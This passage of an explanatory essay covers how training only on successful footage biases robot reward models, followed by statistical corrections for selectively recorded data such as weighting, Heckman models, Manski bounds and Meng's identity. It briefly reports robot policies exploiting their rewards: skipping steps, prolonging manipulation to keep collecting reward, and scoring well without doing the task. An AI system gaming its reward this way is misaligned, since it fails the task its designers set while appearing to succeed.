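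R = ‖φ(o₁) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o₂) − φ(g)‖

which is positive whenever the scene gets closer to the picture of the finished task. With a standard planning program, this reward solved about 30% of the test tasks, and up to 45% when the program could search for longer. Rewards from other vision models did worse with a longer search, because the program found ways to score well without doing the task.

Ma and colleagues treat any stretch of video as an example whose last frame is the goal, so they don't need labels. This assumes that people achieve what they intended. If a stretch ends just after someone knocks over a glass of water, the method treats the spill as the goal, so it depends on footage that mostly shows success.

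Interruptions cause errors too. If a man folding a shirt stops for a two-minute phone call, every frame before the call seems two minutes further from the folded shirt than it should. Verghese and Atkeson (2026) raise this objection in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, noting that people often multitask or hesitate. Unscripted kitchen recordings contain many such interruptions, so footage that shows ordinary behavior more accurately can be worse for this method.

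### A hand that misses the handle

A learner trained only on successful attempts can give a failed one a high score. Suppose every training video shows a hand gripping a microwave handle and pulling it back 30 cm in five steps while the door swings open by 90 degrees. Let h be the distance the hand has moved back and d the angle of the door. The learner must predict how many steps remain, and the three rules below all fit every video perfectly. The last column shows each rule's prediction for a robot that misses the handle and pulls back 30 cm anyway.

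| Rule for the steps remaining | End of a successful video | Robot misses the handle |
|---|---|---|
| Hand only: 5 − h/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Door only: 5 − d/18 | 0 | 5 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 2.5 |

The first rule gives the failed attempt full marks and the third gives it half. More videos of successful openings can't show which rule is right, because all three fit them equally well. One video in which the hand slips off and the person tries again would rule out the first and third, because the hand would be 30 cm back with most of the work still to do. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) describes a method that learns from retries of this kind, which editors usually cut out.

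Real systems make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt to open a drawer even though the robot never gripped the handle and the drawer stayed closed. The model gave only 2 out of 5 to an attempt that did open the drawer, so its scores can be too low as well as too high.

### Scoring the door instead of the hand

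Verghese and Atkeson say that large datasets of human video "generally only contain successful demonstrations", and that a method which attends to the wrong features may therefore reward attempts that only look right. Their own method scores how the object moves. For each task, they selected clips with a matching label from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. Software located the relevant object and tracked points on it, and they trained a model to predict where those points would move next. When the robot tries the task, its reward at each step is

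r = Σ max(cos(predicted movement, observed movement), 0)

The sum runs over the tracked points. The cosine is 1 when the two movements have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the robot misses the microwave handle, the door doesn't move and the robot gets no reward.

In an early version, the robot unexpectedly kept handling the objects without finishing the task, because finishing ended the attempt and stopped the rewards. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting one from the score at each step.

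They first compared their reward in simulation with VIP, a simple reward for success, and a hand-written reward that used the objects' exact positions. Their method, VIP and the hand-written reward did about equally well at opening a cabinet. At opening a microwave, their method clearly beat VIP and nearly matched the hand-written reward.

They then used a real robot arm. Its starting policy, the program that chooses its movements, had learned from ten demonstrations by a person steering the arm. The robot then practiced each task 100 times, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The table shows average success rates over three training runs.

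| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with the motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Practicing with VIP made the robot worse. In one failed microwave attempt, the robot missed the handle but pulled back anyway, and VIP still gave it some reward. In one run of the cloth task, the robot learned to skip picking up the corner and move its gripper straight to the final position.

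Three runs is a small sample for this comparison, and VIP's results for the microwave varied widely. VIP is a single general model that accepts a goal picture for any task, while Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate model for each task. VIP also had to transfer its scores from human hands to a robot arm, so the lack of failures in the footage is only one possible cause of its errors.

The new method learned from the same kind of successful footage. It probably did better because its designers used knowledge from outside the videos to limit the score to the object that the task should change. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, comparing each change the robot makes with the change that a successful attempt would produce. It also uses no recorded failures and reports that robots exploited its reward less.

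Verghese and Atkeson call the predicted movements the preferences of the people in the videos. These preferences are only about where a door should move next once someone has decided to open it. They don't show whether that person would rather have used the stove.

### Adding the robot's own failures

Designers can't always specify in advance which changes matter. The 2026 survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* finds that reward models still learn mostly from successful demonstrations and artificially created failures. The models that process images and text detect dropped objects far more often than misplaced ones, and larger versions score about the same as smaller ones.

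Some developers now train models on real failures. The Robometer reward model learns from successful, mediocre and failed attempts (*FIERCE*, 2026), and it flags a failure when predicted progress drops or stalls (*Robometer*, 2026).

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, combine human video with a robot's own mistakes. They trained three models on about a million samples of human video. One proposes actions, another predicts what each action would do to the scene, and a value model scores the result. For the value model, a frame at time t in an attempt that ends at time T has the target

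V(t) = γ^(T−t) × r

where r is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and γ is a discount factor. VIP's count of frames has no equivalent of the −1.

The robot then made about 400 attempts on its own at simple interactions, such as closing a drawer, and about 27% failed. Chen and colleagues used these attempts to adapt the prediction and value models, partly because human videos contain too few of the kinds of failures robots make. For each task, they also gave the robot 25 demonstrations and two rounds of 20 practice attempts.

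When a practice attempt fails, the method finds a similar moment in a successful attempt and uses it to generate several alternative actions. It predicts the result of each, then trains the robot on the highest-scoring action in place of the original. People only reset the scene and record whether each attempt succeeded.

Across seven tasks on two robots, average success rose from 40% to 81%. On the five tasks for one of the robots, Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

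| Version | Average success, five tasks |
|---|---|
| Before practice | 41.3% |
| Full method | 85.3% |
| Without human video | 52.0% |
| With robot recordings in place of human video | 61.3% |
| Without corrections to failed attempts | 62.7% |
| Without the 400 initial attempts | 65.3% |

Each figure comes from 75 trials, so gaps of 20 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance. Human video contributed the most, despite containing few robot-like failures. The footage presumably provides general knowledge of how drawers and doors move, which successful attempts show well.

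The row without corrections is more informative than the last row. The version without corrections had the same failed attempts, so it could learn what to avoid but not what to do instead. The last row doesn't isolate the value of failures, because the initial attempts also taught the models how a gripper differs from a hand, and the version without those attempts still learned from failures during practice.

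The corrections often work. The researchers returned the robot to 30 moments from failed attempts. It recovered in 19 cases when it carried out the highest-scoring action, and in one case when it carried out the lowest-scoring action.

The method still needs successes, because it corrects a failure only when it can find a similar successful moment. It produced usable corrections for all 14 of the small errors examined, but for only 10 of the 15 larger ones. It also produced corrections for 3 of 8 attempts where the robot had already made the task impossible, so it doesn't reliably detect damage that can't be undone.

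### What more footage improves

When Chen and colleagues used only half of their human video, success fell to 60%. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* tests how far the gains from more video continue in a different kind of model. The model takes the first frame of a video, a description and the movements of the person's body, and generates the frames that follow. A robot could use such a model to predict the effects of its actions.

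The researchers trained versions of the model on 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 hours of first-person footage, with each set including all of the smaller ones. They tested the models on 150 clips from a separate recording campaign with different people and places. Software traced the hands and the objects they handled in the real and generated videos, and the score measured how much the outlines overlapped. A perfect score would be 1, but tracing errors lower the achievable maximum.

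Some versions also received a drawing of the person's skeleton for every frame, which made the hands much easier to place. The table gives the results for those versions of the main model.

| | Score at 10,000 hours | Estimated ceiling with unlimited data | Highest achievable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.779 | 0.800 | 0.93 |
| Objects | 0.513 | 0.565 | 0.90 |

The object score reached only 0.527 at 30,000 hours. Versions without the skeleton leveled off at almost the same hand score, 0.811, but their object scores were still rising steadily, so the researchers couldn't estimate a ceiling for them. A model four times as large raised the object ceiling by 0.034.

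In some of the generated videos, the hands are in the right place but a rigid board stretches, a cucumber vanishes or a spoon stays on the table. The researchers give several reasons. The usual training method rewards accuracy across the whole frame, most of which is background, so small objects count for little. Contact forces are invisible, the hand hides the point of contact, and a single picture may not show how heavy or stiff an object is. When they made training harder in regions where objects moved near the hands, the object score at 30,000 hours rose from 0.527 to 0.546. Doing the same in random regions at 10,000 hours had almost no effect.

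The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of selection bias, because it varied how much footage the model saw but not how that footage was chosen, and the larger amounts also came with more training steps. The published examples don't suggest a bias towards success either. In simulated robot tasks, the model showed a laptop staying closed when it should have opened and a can stuck at the edge of a bin when it should have dropped in. A model that had learned that actions always work would make the opposite mistakes, as the driving models did when they seldom depicted an imminent collision. A few chosen examples can't settle whether the model has such a bias. Researchers could test for it by training two models on the same number of hours of footage, one with many more fumbles and retries.

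### Footage of things going wrong

Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, argue that ordinary video datasets are "biased towards successful outcomes" because the people in them are usually competent. They instead collected 20,338 short clips, more than 50 hours in total, from YouTube compilations of "fail" videos. Paid workers marked when each labeled clip started to go wrong, and the researchers dropped clips in which most workers saw no failure.

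The best model located this moment to within one second in 75.9% of cases, compared with 88.0% for a person. Always choosing the same point, around the middle of the clip, was right 53.1% of the time. People who make compilations presumably leave a few seconds on either side of the accident, so a model could do fairly well by learning how they edit. The models had particular trouble when the cause was something in the surroundings, such as ice, or when recognizing it required knowledge, such as that fire is hot.

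Clips chosen because they show accidents can teach a program what an accident looks like, but not how often accidents happen. Adding videos of successful attempts doesn't solve the problem, because the failure rate in the combined data depends on how many of each the developer includes.

Compilations also favor funny failures, such as someone falling off a raft, over unfunny ones, such as a hand missing a microwave handle by a centimeter. A robot arm most needs to recognize the second kind, and Chen and colleagues got such failures from the robot itself.

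### Carrying the plates in one trip

Successes are good material for teaching a skill, whether folding shirts or making omelettes, but they mislead anyone who wants to know how people typically do something, what it costs them or how risky it is. Suppose a robot has to carry a stack of plates to a cupboard, and can do so in one trip of 30 seconds or two trips that take 60 seconds altogether. Carrying the full stack ends in a crash 5% of the time, and cleaning up takes 20 minutes. Two smaller loads almost never fall. The expected time is

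one trip: 30 + 0.05 × 1,200 = 90 seconds

two trips: 60 seconds

If the training videos include only successful deliveries, the 20 minutes never appear. At 30 frames a second, the frame-counting method assigns −900 to the start of the single trip and −1,800 to the start of the two trips, so the robot would choose the single trip, which is riskier.

A robot that copies people might avoid carrying too many plates at once. Most people know that tall stacks fall, so if most of the videos show people making two trips, the robot would also make two trips, even if it had never seen a broken plate. A robot that searches for the highest reward lacks this protection because it can discover for itself that one trip is faster. Copying is also unsafe if the dataset's builders kept only videos with many views, since someone carrying twelve stacked plates probably attracts more viewers than someone making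 two trips.

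## Statistical corrections for selected records

A robot that had watched only successful deliveries would choose the safer option of making two trips if its designers could tell it how many crashes the footage left out. Statisticians have developed several ways to allow for missing cases, mostly because so many people decline to answer surveys. These methods all rely on an assumption about the missing cases or on information from outside the record.

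### Weighting each case by its chance of inclusion

In the earlier example of 1,000 arrivals, the dataset contained 20 late ones, which each had a 10% chance of inclusion, and 8 punctual ones, which each had a 1% chance. Inverse probability weighting divides each case by its chance of inclusion, so a late arrival counts as 10 and a punctual one as 100. This gives back the true figures of 200 late and 800 punctual arrivals. For a survey, Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, writes the calculation as

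Σ RᵢYᵢ / πᵢ

where Yᵢ is person i's answer, Rᵢ is 1 if that person responded and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability of responding. Dividing the sum by the size of the population gives the average answer.

The estimate is wrong if the assumed probabilities of entering the dataset are wrong. If an analyst believes that only 5% of late arrivals enter the dataset when 10% do, each recorded late arrival counts as 20 instead of 10, and lateness appears to be 33% instead of 20%. The weights then imply 1,200 arrivals. An analyst who knew that there had been 1,000 would spot the mistake, but for a collection of blog posts the total number of arrivals is unknown.

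Even with correct weights, the estimate is noisy because eight of the 28 cases supply 800 of the 1,000 estimated arrivals. If the dataset had happened to include five punctual arrivals instead of eight, the estimate of lateness would be 29% instead of 20%. By the standard formula for unequal weights, the 28 weighted cases give about as much precision as 12 unweighted ones.

Survey researchers seldom know anyone's probability of responding, so they estimate it from characteristics such as age and education. This works if respondents resemble nonrespondents of the same age and education, in which case statisticians call the nonresponse ignorable. It fails if people's answers affect whether they respond, in which case statisticians call the data missing not at random.

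### Adjusting the mix of people

Poststratification divides the population into groups, or cells, and weights each cell's average answer by the cell's size in the population:

estimate = Σ Nⱼŷⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j and ŷⱼ is the estimated answer for that cell.

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, tested statistical correction on a very unrepresentative sample. In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, they polled players on the Xbox gaming platform and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost with about 48% of the two-party vote.

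Wang and colleagues divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This made 176,256 cells, about one for every two respondents, so many had hardly any data. They filled the gaps with multilevel regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic from everyone who shares it. The estimate for an elderly woman in Vermont, for example, draws on elderly people, women and Vermonters throughout the sample. They took the cell sizes from 2008 exit polls. The day before the election, their estimate of Obama's support was 0.6 percentage points from the result, and the median error across the states was 1.8 points.

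The method depends on adjusting for the right characteristics. When Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) also adjusted the Xbox data for party, they found that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded. An analyst who adjusted only for age and sex would have mistaken these shifts in response for voters changing their minds.

Cerina and Duch, in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, propose the same technique for social media, where simple totals are typically severely biased. It should help when the people posting don't represent the population, but it can't correct for their choice of what to post. In the earlier example of a city and a town, the posts showed 71% and 53% of arrivals as late, when the true figures were 20% and 10%. If each place has half the population, weighting them equally gives an estimate of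 62%, while the true figure is 15%.

### Modeling the decision to record

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman proposed modeling the behavior and its recording together. Let y be how many minutes late someone arrives, x the length of their commute, and w whatever the analyst knows that might affect whether they post about it. The two equations are

y = βx + ε

posted if γw + ν > 0

where ε and ν are influences that the analyst can't see. If disorganized people are both later and more talkative, ε and ν are correlated, and the posts exaggerate lateness. Heckman assumed that ε and ν follow a joint normal distribution. The average lateness in the posts is then

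βx + cσλ(γw)

where c is the correlation between ε and ν, σ is the standard deviation of ε, and λ is a known function that is large when posting is unlikely and close to zero when it is nearly certain. The analyst first estimates γ, which requires knowing w for people who didn't post as well as for those who did. Adding λ to the regression for lateness then separates the effect of selection from the effect of the commute.

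The separation is fragile if w contains only the commute. λ then depends only on x and is close to a straight line over much of its range, so the regression can barely separate the effect of long commutes on lateness from their effect on whether late people post. Only the slight curve in λ distinguishes the two, and that curve comes from assuming normal distributions. The model therefore needs a variable that affects recording but not behavior, such as whether a train line has a phone signal. If passengers with a signal post more often and describe shorter delays on average, this suggests that the few posts from other lines come disproportionately from people with long delays.

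*Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) tests how much its estimates change when the baseline model also includes respondents' ratings of how easy it was to get online for the survey. When the researchers assumed that half of people were missing, the estimated correlation between responding and answering a certain way changed by less than 0.02. When they assumed that 80% were missing, it changed by 0.04–0.05 for two of the questions. These changes are small, but uploads omit far more than 80% of what people do, so a model of uploads would depend much more on its assumptions.

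### What could serve for uploads

It is hard to find a variable that affects only whether something is recorded. *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* (2023) uses interviewers' experience to correct for people in Botswana who refused an HIV test, on the grounds that experience affects refusals but not infection. Bailey recommends creating the variable by random assignment, as pollsters for the *New York Times* and Siena College did when they offered some Wisconsin adults $30 to respond.

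An app could do something similar by prompting a random half of its users to post about their arrival. Suppose each half makes 1,000 arrivals. The unprompted half produces 20 late and 8 punctual posts, and the prompted half produces 105 late and 73 punctual ones. The late share of posts falls from 71% to 59% as more people post, which suggests that late people were overrepresented. If the prompt multiplied everyone's odds of posting by the same factor, only a true lateness rate of about 20% fits both sets of posts.

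That condition is the method's main weakness. If the prompt appealed mainly to punctual people, lateness would also fall as a share of posts, even if the original posts had been representative. Bailey warns that a bad variable of this kind can produce a worse estimate than ordinary weighting. In his 2019 survey, the method estimated support for Trump in the Midwest at 10 points higher than conventional weighting did, but he doesn't treat that gap as proof that the conventional estimate was wrong.

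The variable must also noticeably affect whether a behavior is recorded. In one survey that randomized its postcards, title, questionnaire and presentation of a cash incentive, *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) found only a weak association between these features and whether people responded (p = 0.42).

For videos, a platform could randomly vary how prominent the upload button is. An unexpected outage that blocks uploads for a few hours might also work, since it can't affect a dinner that somebody has already cooked. But only the platform knows which users saw which button, and even it doesn't know how many dinners they cooked. A developer who collects public videos knows neither.

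### Finding the same event in two records

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. If the first catch has n₁ fish, the second has n₂, and m of those carry a mark, the pond contains about

N = n₁n₂ / m

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two selected records to estimate the total number of events, which a comparison of their shares cannot do. It works only if the analyst can recognize the same event in both records. Suppose 20 people post about a late arrival, 40 claim a refund from the train company for one, and four do both. The estimated number of late arrivals is 20 × 40 / 4 = 200.

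The formula assumes that posting and claiming are independent, but people who complain to a company probably complain online too. If ten people did both, the estimate would fall to 80. With three or more records, an analyst can model some of this dependence, but not a tendency that affects all the records together.

Passengers don't claim refunds for trains that arrive on time, so these two records can't be used to estimate the number of punctual arrivals or the share of arrivals that were late. Matching records is also difficult online, where the same person may use different names. Copies of one video on two sites aren't independent records of the event, because both result from the uploader's single decision to film it.

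### Assuming nothing about the missing cases

The economist Charles Manski starts from what the data show when nobody assumes anything about the missing cases. Let f be the share of cases that someone recorded and m the share of recorded cases that were late. The true share p then satisfies

mf ≤ p ≤ mf + (1 − f)

The lower limit is the share of late cases if none of the missing cases were late, and the upper limit is the share if all of them were. The width of the range is always 1 − f, the share missing. If 28 of 1,000 arrivals were recorded and 20 of those were late, the true share of late arrivals lies between 2% and 99.2%.

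In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) calculate a margin of error that covers both sampling and nonresponse for a *New York Times*/Siena poll of 1,532 voters. About 1.4% of the people contacted responded. The poll reported a margin of 2.8 percentage points for sampling alone, but adding nonresponse raises it to about 49 points. The safest single estimate of Trump's support is then the middle of the range, almost exactly 50%, although 54% of respondents who named one of the two candidates chose him.

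These bounds are valid but not very useful. Election results show that polls seldom miss by anything close to 49 points, so people who decline to answer evidently aren't completely different from those who do. Dominitz and Manski also show how partial knowledge about nonrespondents narrows the bounds.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been tested, *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) could narrow the infection rate only to a range about 50 percentage points wide, even with assumptions about how infection rates differed between tested and untested people. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) limited how selective testing could have been. Assuming only the direction of selection was enough to rule out a death rate as low as flu's. Limiting its degree as well made the bounds much tighter but less credible, as with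 the factor K in the lateness example.

### Two million people worth four hundred

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average. Let G be the quantity of interest and let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The sample average is the population average of RG divided by the population average of R, so its error equals the covariance of R and G divided by f, the share of the population in the sample. The covariance is the correlation ρ between R and G, multiplied by their standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for R and σ for G. Dividing by f gives

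error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

In the lateness example, ρ is 0.22, f is 0.028 and σ is 0.4. The formula gives an error of 51 percentage points, which is the difference between 71% and 20%.

Much smaller correlations still do a great deal of damage. Suppose that 1% of American voters, about 2.3 million people, tell a pollster whom they support, and that the true split is even. With ρ = 0.005, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. To find a random sample that is typically wrong by as much, Meng's formula for the effective sample size is

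n ≈ f / ((1 − f)ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 400

In this example, a correlation of 0.005 corresponds to a small difference in response rates: 1.05% of one candidate's supporters respond, compared with 0.95% of the other's. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million people would be about 0.06 percentage points, so the pollster would be almost certain of an incorrect estimate.

Collecting more data doesn't help if the extra data arrive in the same selective way, even though √((1 − f)/f) shrinks as f grows. If both inclusion rates in the lateness example doubled, the dataset would contain 40 late and 16 punctual arrivals, and late ones would still make up 71%. The correlation would rise from 0.22 to 0.31 and exactly offset the decrease in √((1 − f)/f).

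Meng's identity explains an error but can't correct it by itself, because calculating ρ requires data on people outside the sample. Once the true result is known, an analyst can calculate ρ and use it to correct the next survey. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, did this with a survey of 60,000 American adults. The survey had underestimated Trump's support in 2016, and Chooi applied the average ρ from that year to the unweighted 2024 data. The typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 to 5 percentage points. Without the correction, the 4,035 responses from California gave an estimate about as accurate as one from 13 random responses.

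This worked because people's reluctance to respond was similar in the two elections. Chooi acknowledges that their reluctance might change, especially if the survey's method of finding people changes.

### Surveys of vaccination

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign provided an unusually good test of weighting because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's figures for first doses among adults with estimates from three surveys.

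| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses estimated vaccine uptake less accurately than 10 random responses would have. All three surveys had weighted their results. The Facebook survey didn't weight for education or race, and it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. But the Census survey weighted for both and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. Its remaining error must come from differences between people of the same race and education, perhaps in politics or in how rural their area is.

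Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, the variables used to weight the Facebook survey. The overestimate rose from one point to two, while the Facebook survey's was 11 at that time. Finding respondents by mail and lending tablets to those without internet access evidently mattered more than the choice of weights. Small size alone didn't make a survey accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the CDC figure.

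The errors grew between January and May, so the surveys exaggerated the trend as well as the level. Bradley and colleagues note that this can happen even if people's willingness to respond stays the same. For example, if vaccinated people are always twice as likely to respond, a true 10% appears as 18% and a true 50% as 67%. A comparison of odds would still be correct, as it was for the city and the town. The two large surveys' rankings of states barely agreed with the CDC's in March but matched them much better by May.

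### From people to acts

Most of these corrections were designed for surveys, where the main problem is who responds. The equivalent for training data is to weight posts by their authors' age and region, which is often impossible because scraped text comes without that information.

To correct for which acts people record, a developer needs weights that depend on the act. One possibility is poststratification with activities as the cells. The developer could take the time people spend on work, television and cooking from a time-use survey and weight video to match. The weighted footage would add no information about how people divide their time, since that came from the survey. But a model trained on it would be exposed to each activity in proportion to the time people spend on it, and could learn what people do during it.

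Selection within each activity would remain. If people film Sunday roasts more often than toast, the cooking footage will still contain too many roasts. A single document may also describe several acts that need different weights. A post about arriving late for a plate of lentils needs a weight of 10 for the lateness and probably a far larger one for the lentils.

These methods also cannot undo a camera's effect on the behavior it recorded. An analyst could use the São Paulo hospital's sensor data to correct the rate of hand cleaning, but every clip of an audit would still show people who knew someone was watching.

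### Whether a network keeps the weights

Reweighting training data usually means multiplying each example's contribution to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by a weight. Statisticians can prove that this corrects selection bias in simple models when the weights are right. The effect on large neural networks is harder to predict because they can fit almost every training example.

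Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights had a clear effect early in training that later disappeared. With enough training, most weights between 256:1 and 1:256 gave the same results as no weights. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout didn't.

Suppose a network learns to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and each dog picture counts 100 times as much as each cat picture. At first the weights push the network towards getting the dogs right. Once it classifies every training picture correctly, it has no mistakes left for the weights to multiply. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain mathematically why the effect of the weights fades when a model can separate its training data.

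Predicting the next word is different, because the same opening can have several correct continuations. If "this morning I was" precedes "late" in 20 posts and "on time" in 8, the loss is lowest when the model gives "late" a probability of 71%. If the developer weights the "late" posts by 10 and the "on time" posts by 100, that probability falls to 20%. Weights should therefore keep their effect here unless the model memorizes the individual posts. Memorization is a risk, because a weight of 100 has much the same effect as showing the model those eight posts a hundred times.

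This argument is based on how the loss works, and it needs testing. Researchers could train otherwise identical language models with and without such weights, ask each how often people are late, and compare the answers with door-entry records from offices.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes newer methods that learn the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. Several are meant to make models more robust, for example against inputs altered to cause mistakes. These weights needn't resemble the inverse of the inclusion rates, so a more robust model may be just as wrong about how often people are late.

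### Testing the correction

The 28 recorded arrivals do not show whether the 20% or the 33% estimate is right. Door timestamps for 300 randomly chosen arrivals would estimate the share of late arrivals to within about 5 percentage points, enough to reject 33% if the true share is 20%.

A benchmark can't test a correction that already uses it. The final weights in Chooi's 60,000-person survey incorporate the 2024 election result, so they automatically bring the estimates closer to it. Bradley and colleagues note that another survey panel began weighting to the CDC's vaccination figures in June 2021. Its error on vaccination has been zero by design since then, which doesn't show that its answers on other subjects are right.

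The Xbox forecast is better evidence because it used exit polls from 2008 and could have been wrong about the 2012 result. Chooi's correction also used only data from before the 2024 election. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* uses records of repeated attempts to reach people. It reports that this removed the nonresponse bias from estimates of voter turnout, which researchers can check against official counts.

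A developer with door timestamps from ten offices could estimate inclusion rates from five of them, correct the posts about the other five, and compare the results with those offices' timestamps. If the corrected figures are no closer than the raw ones, the correction isn't worth using. If they are much closer, the developer has some reason to apply the correction to similar offices without timestamps. Correcting posts about another behavior, such as eating dinner, would require a separate test.
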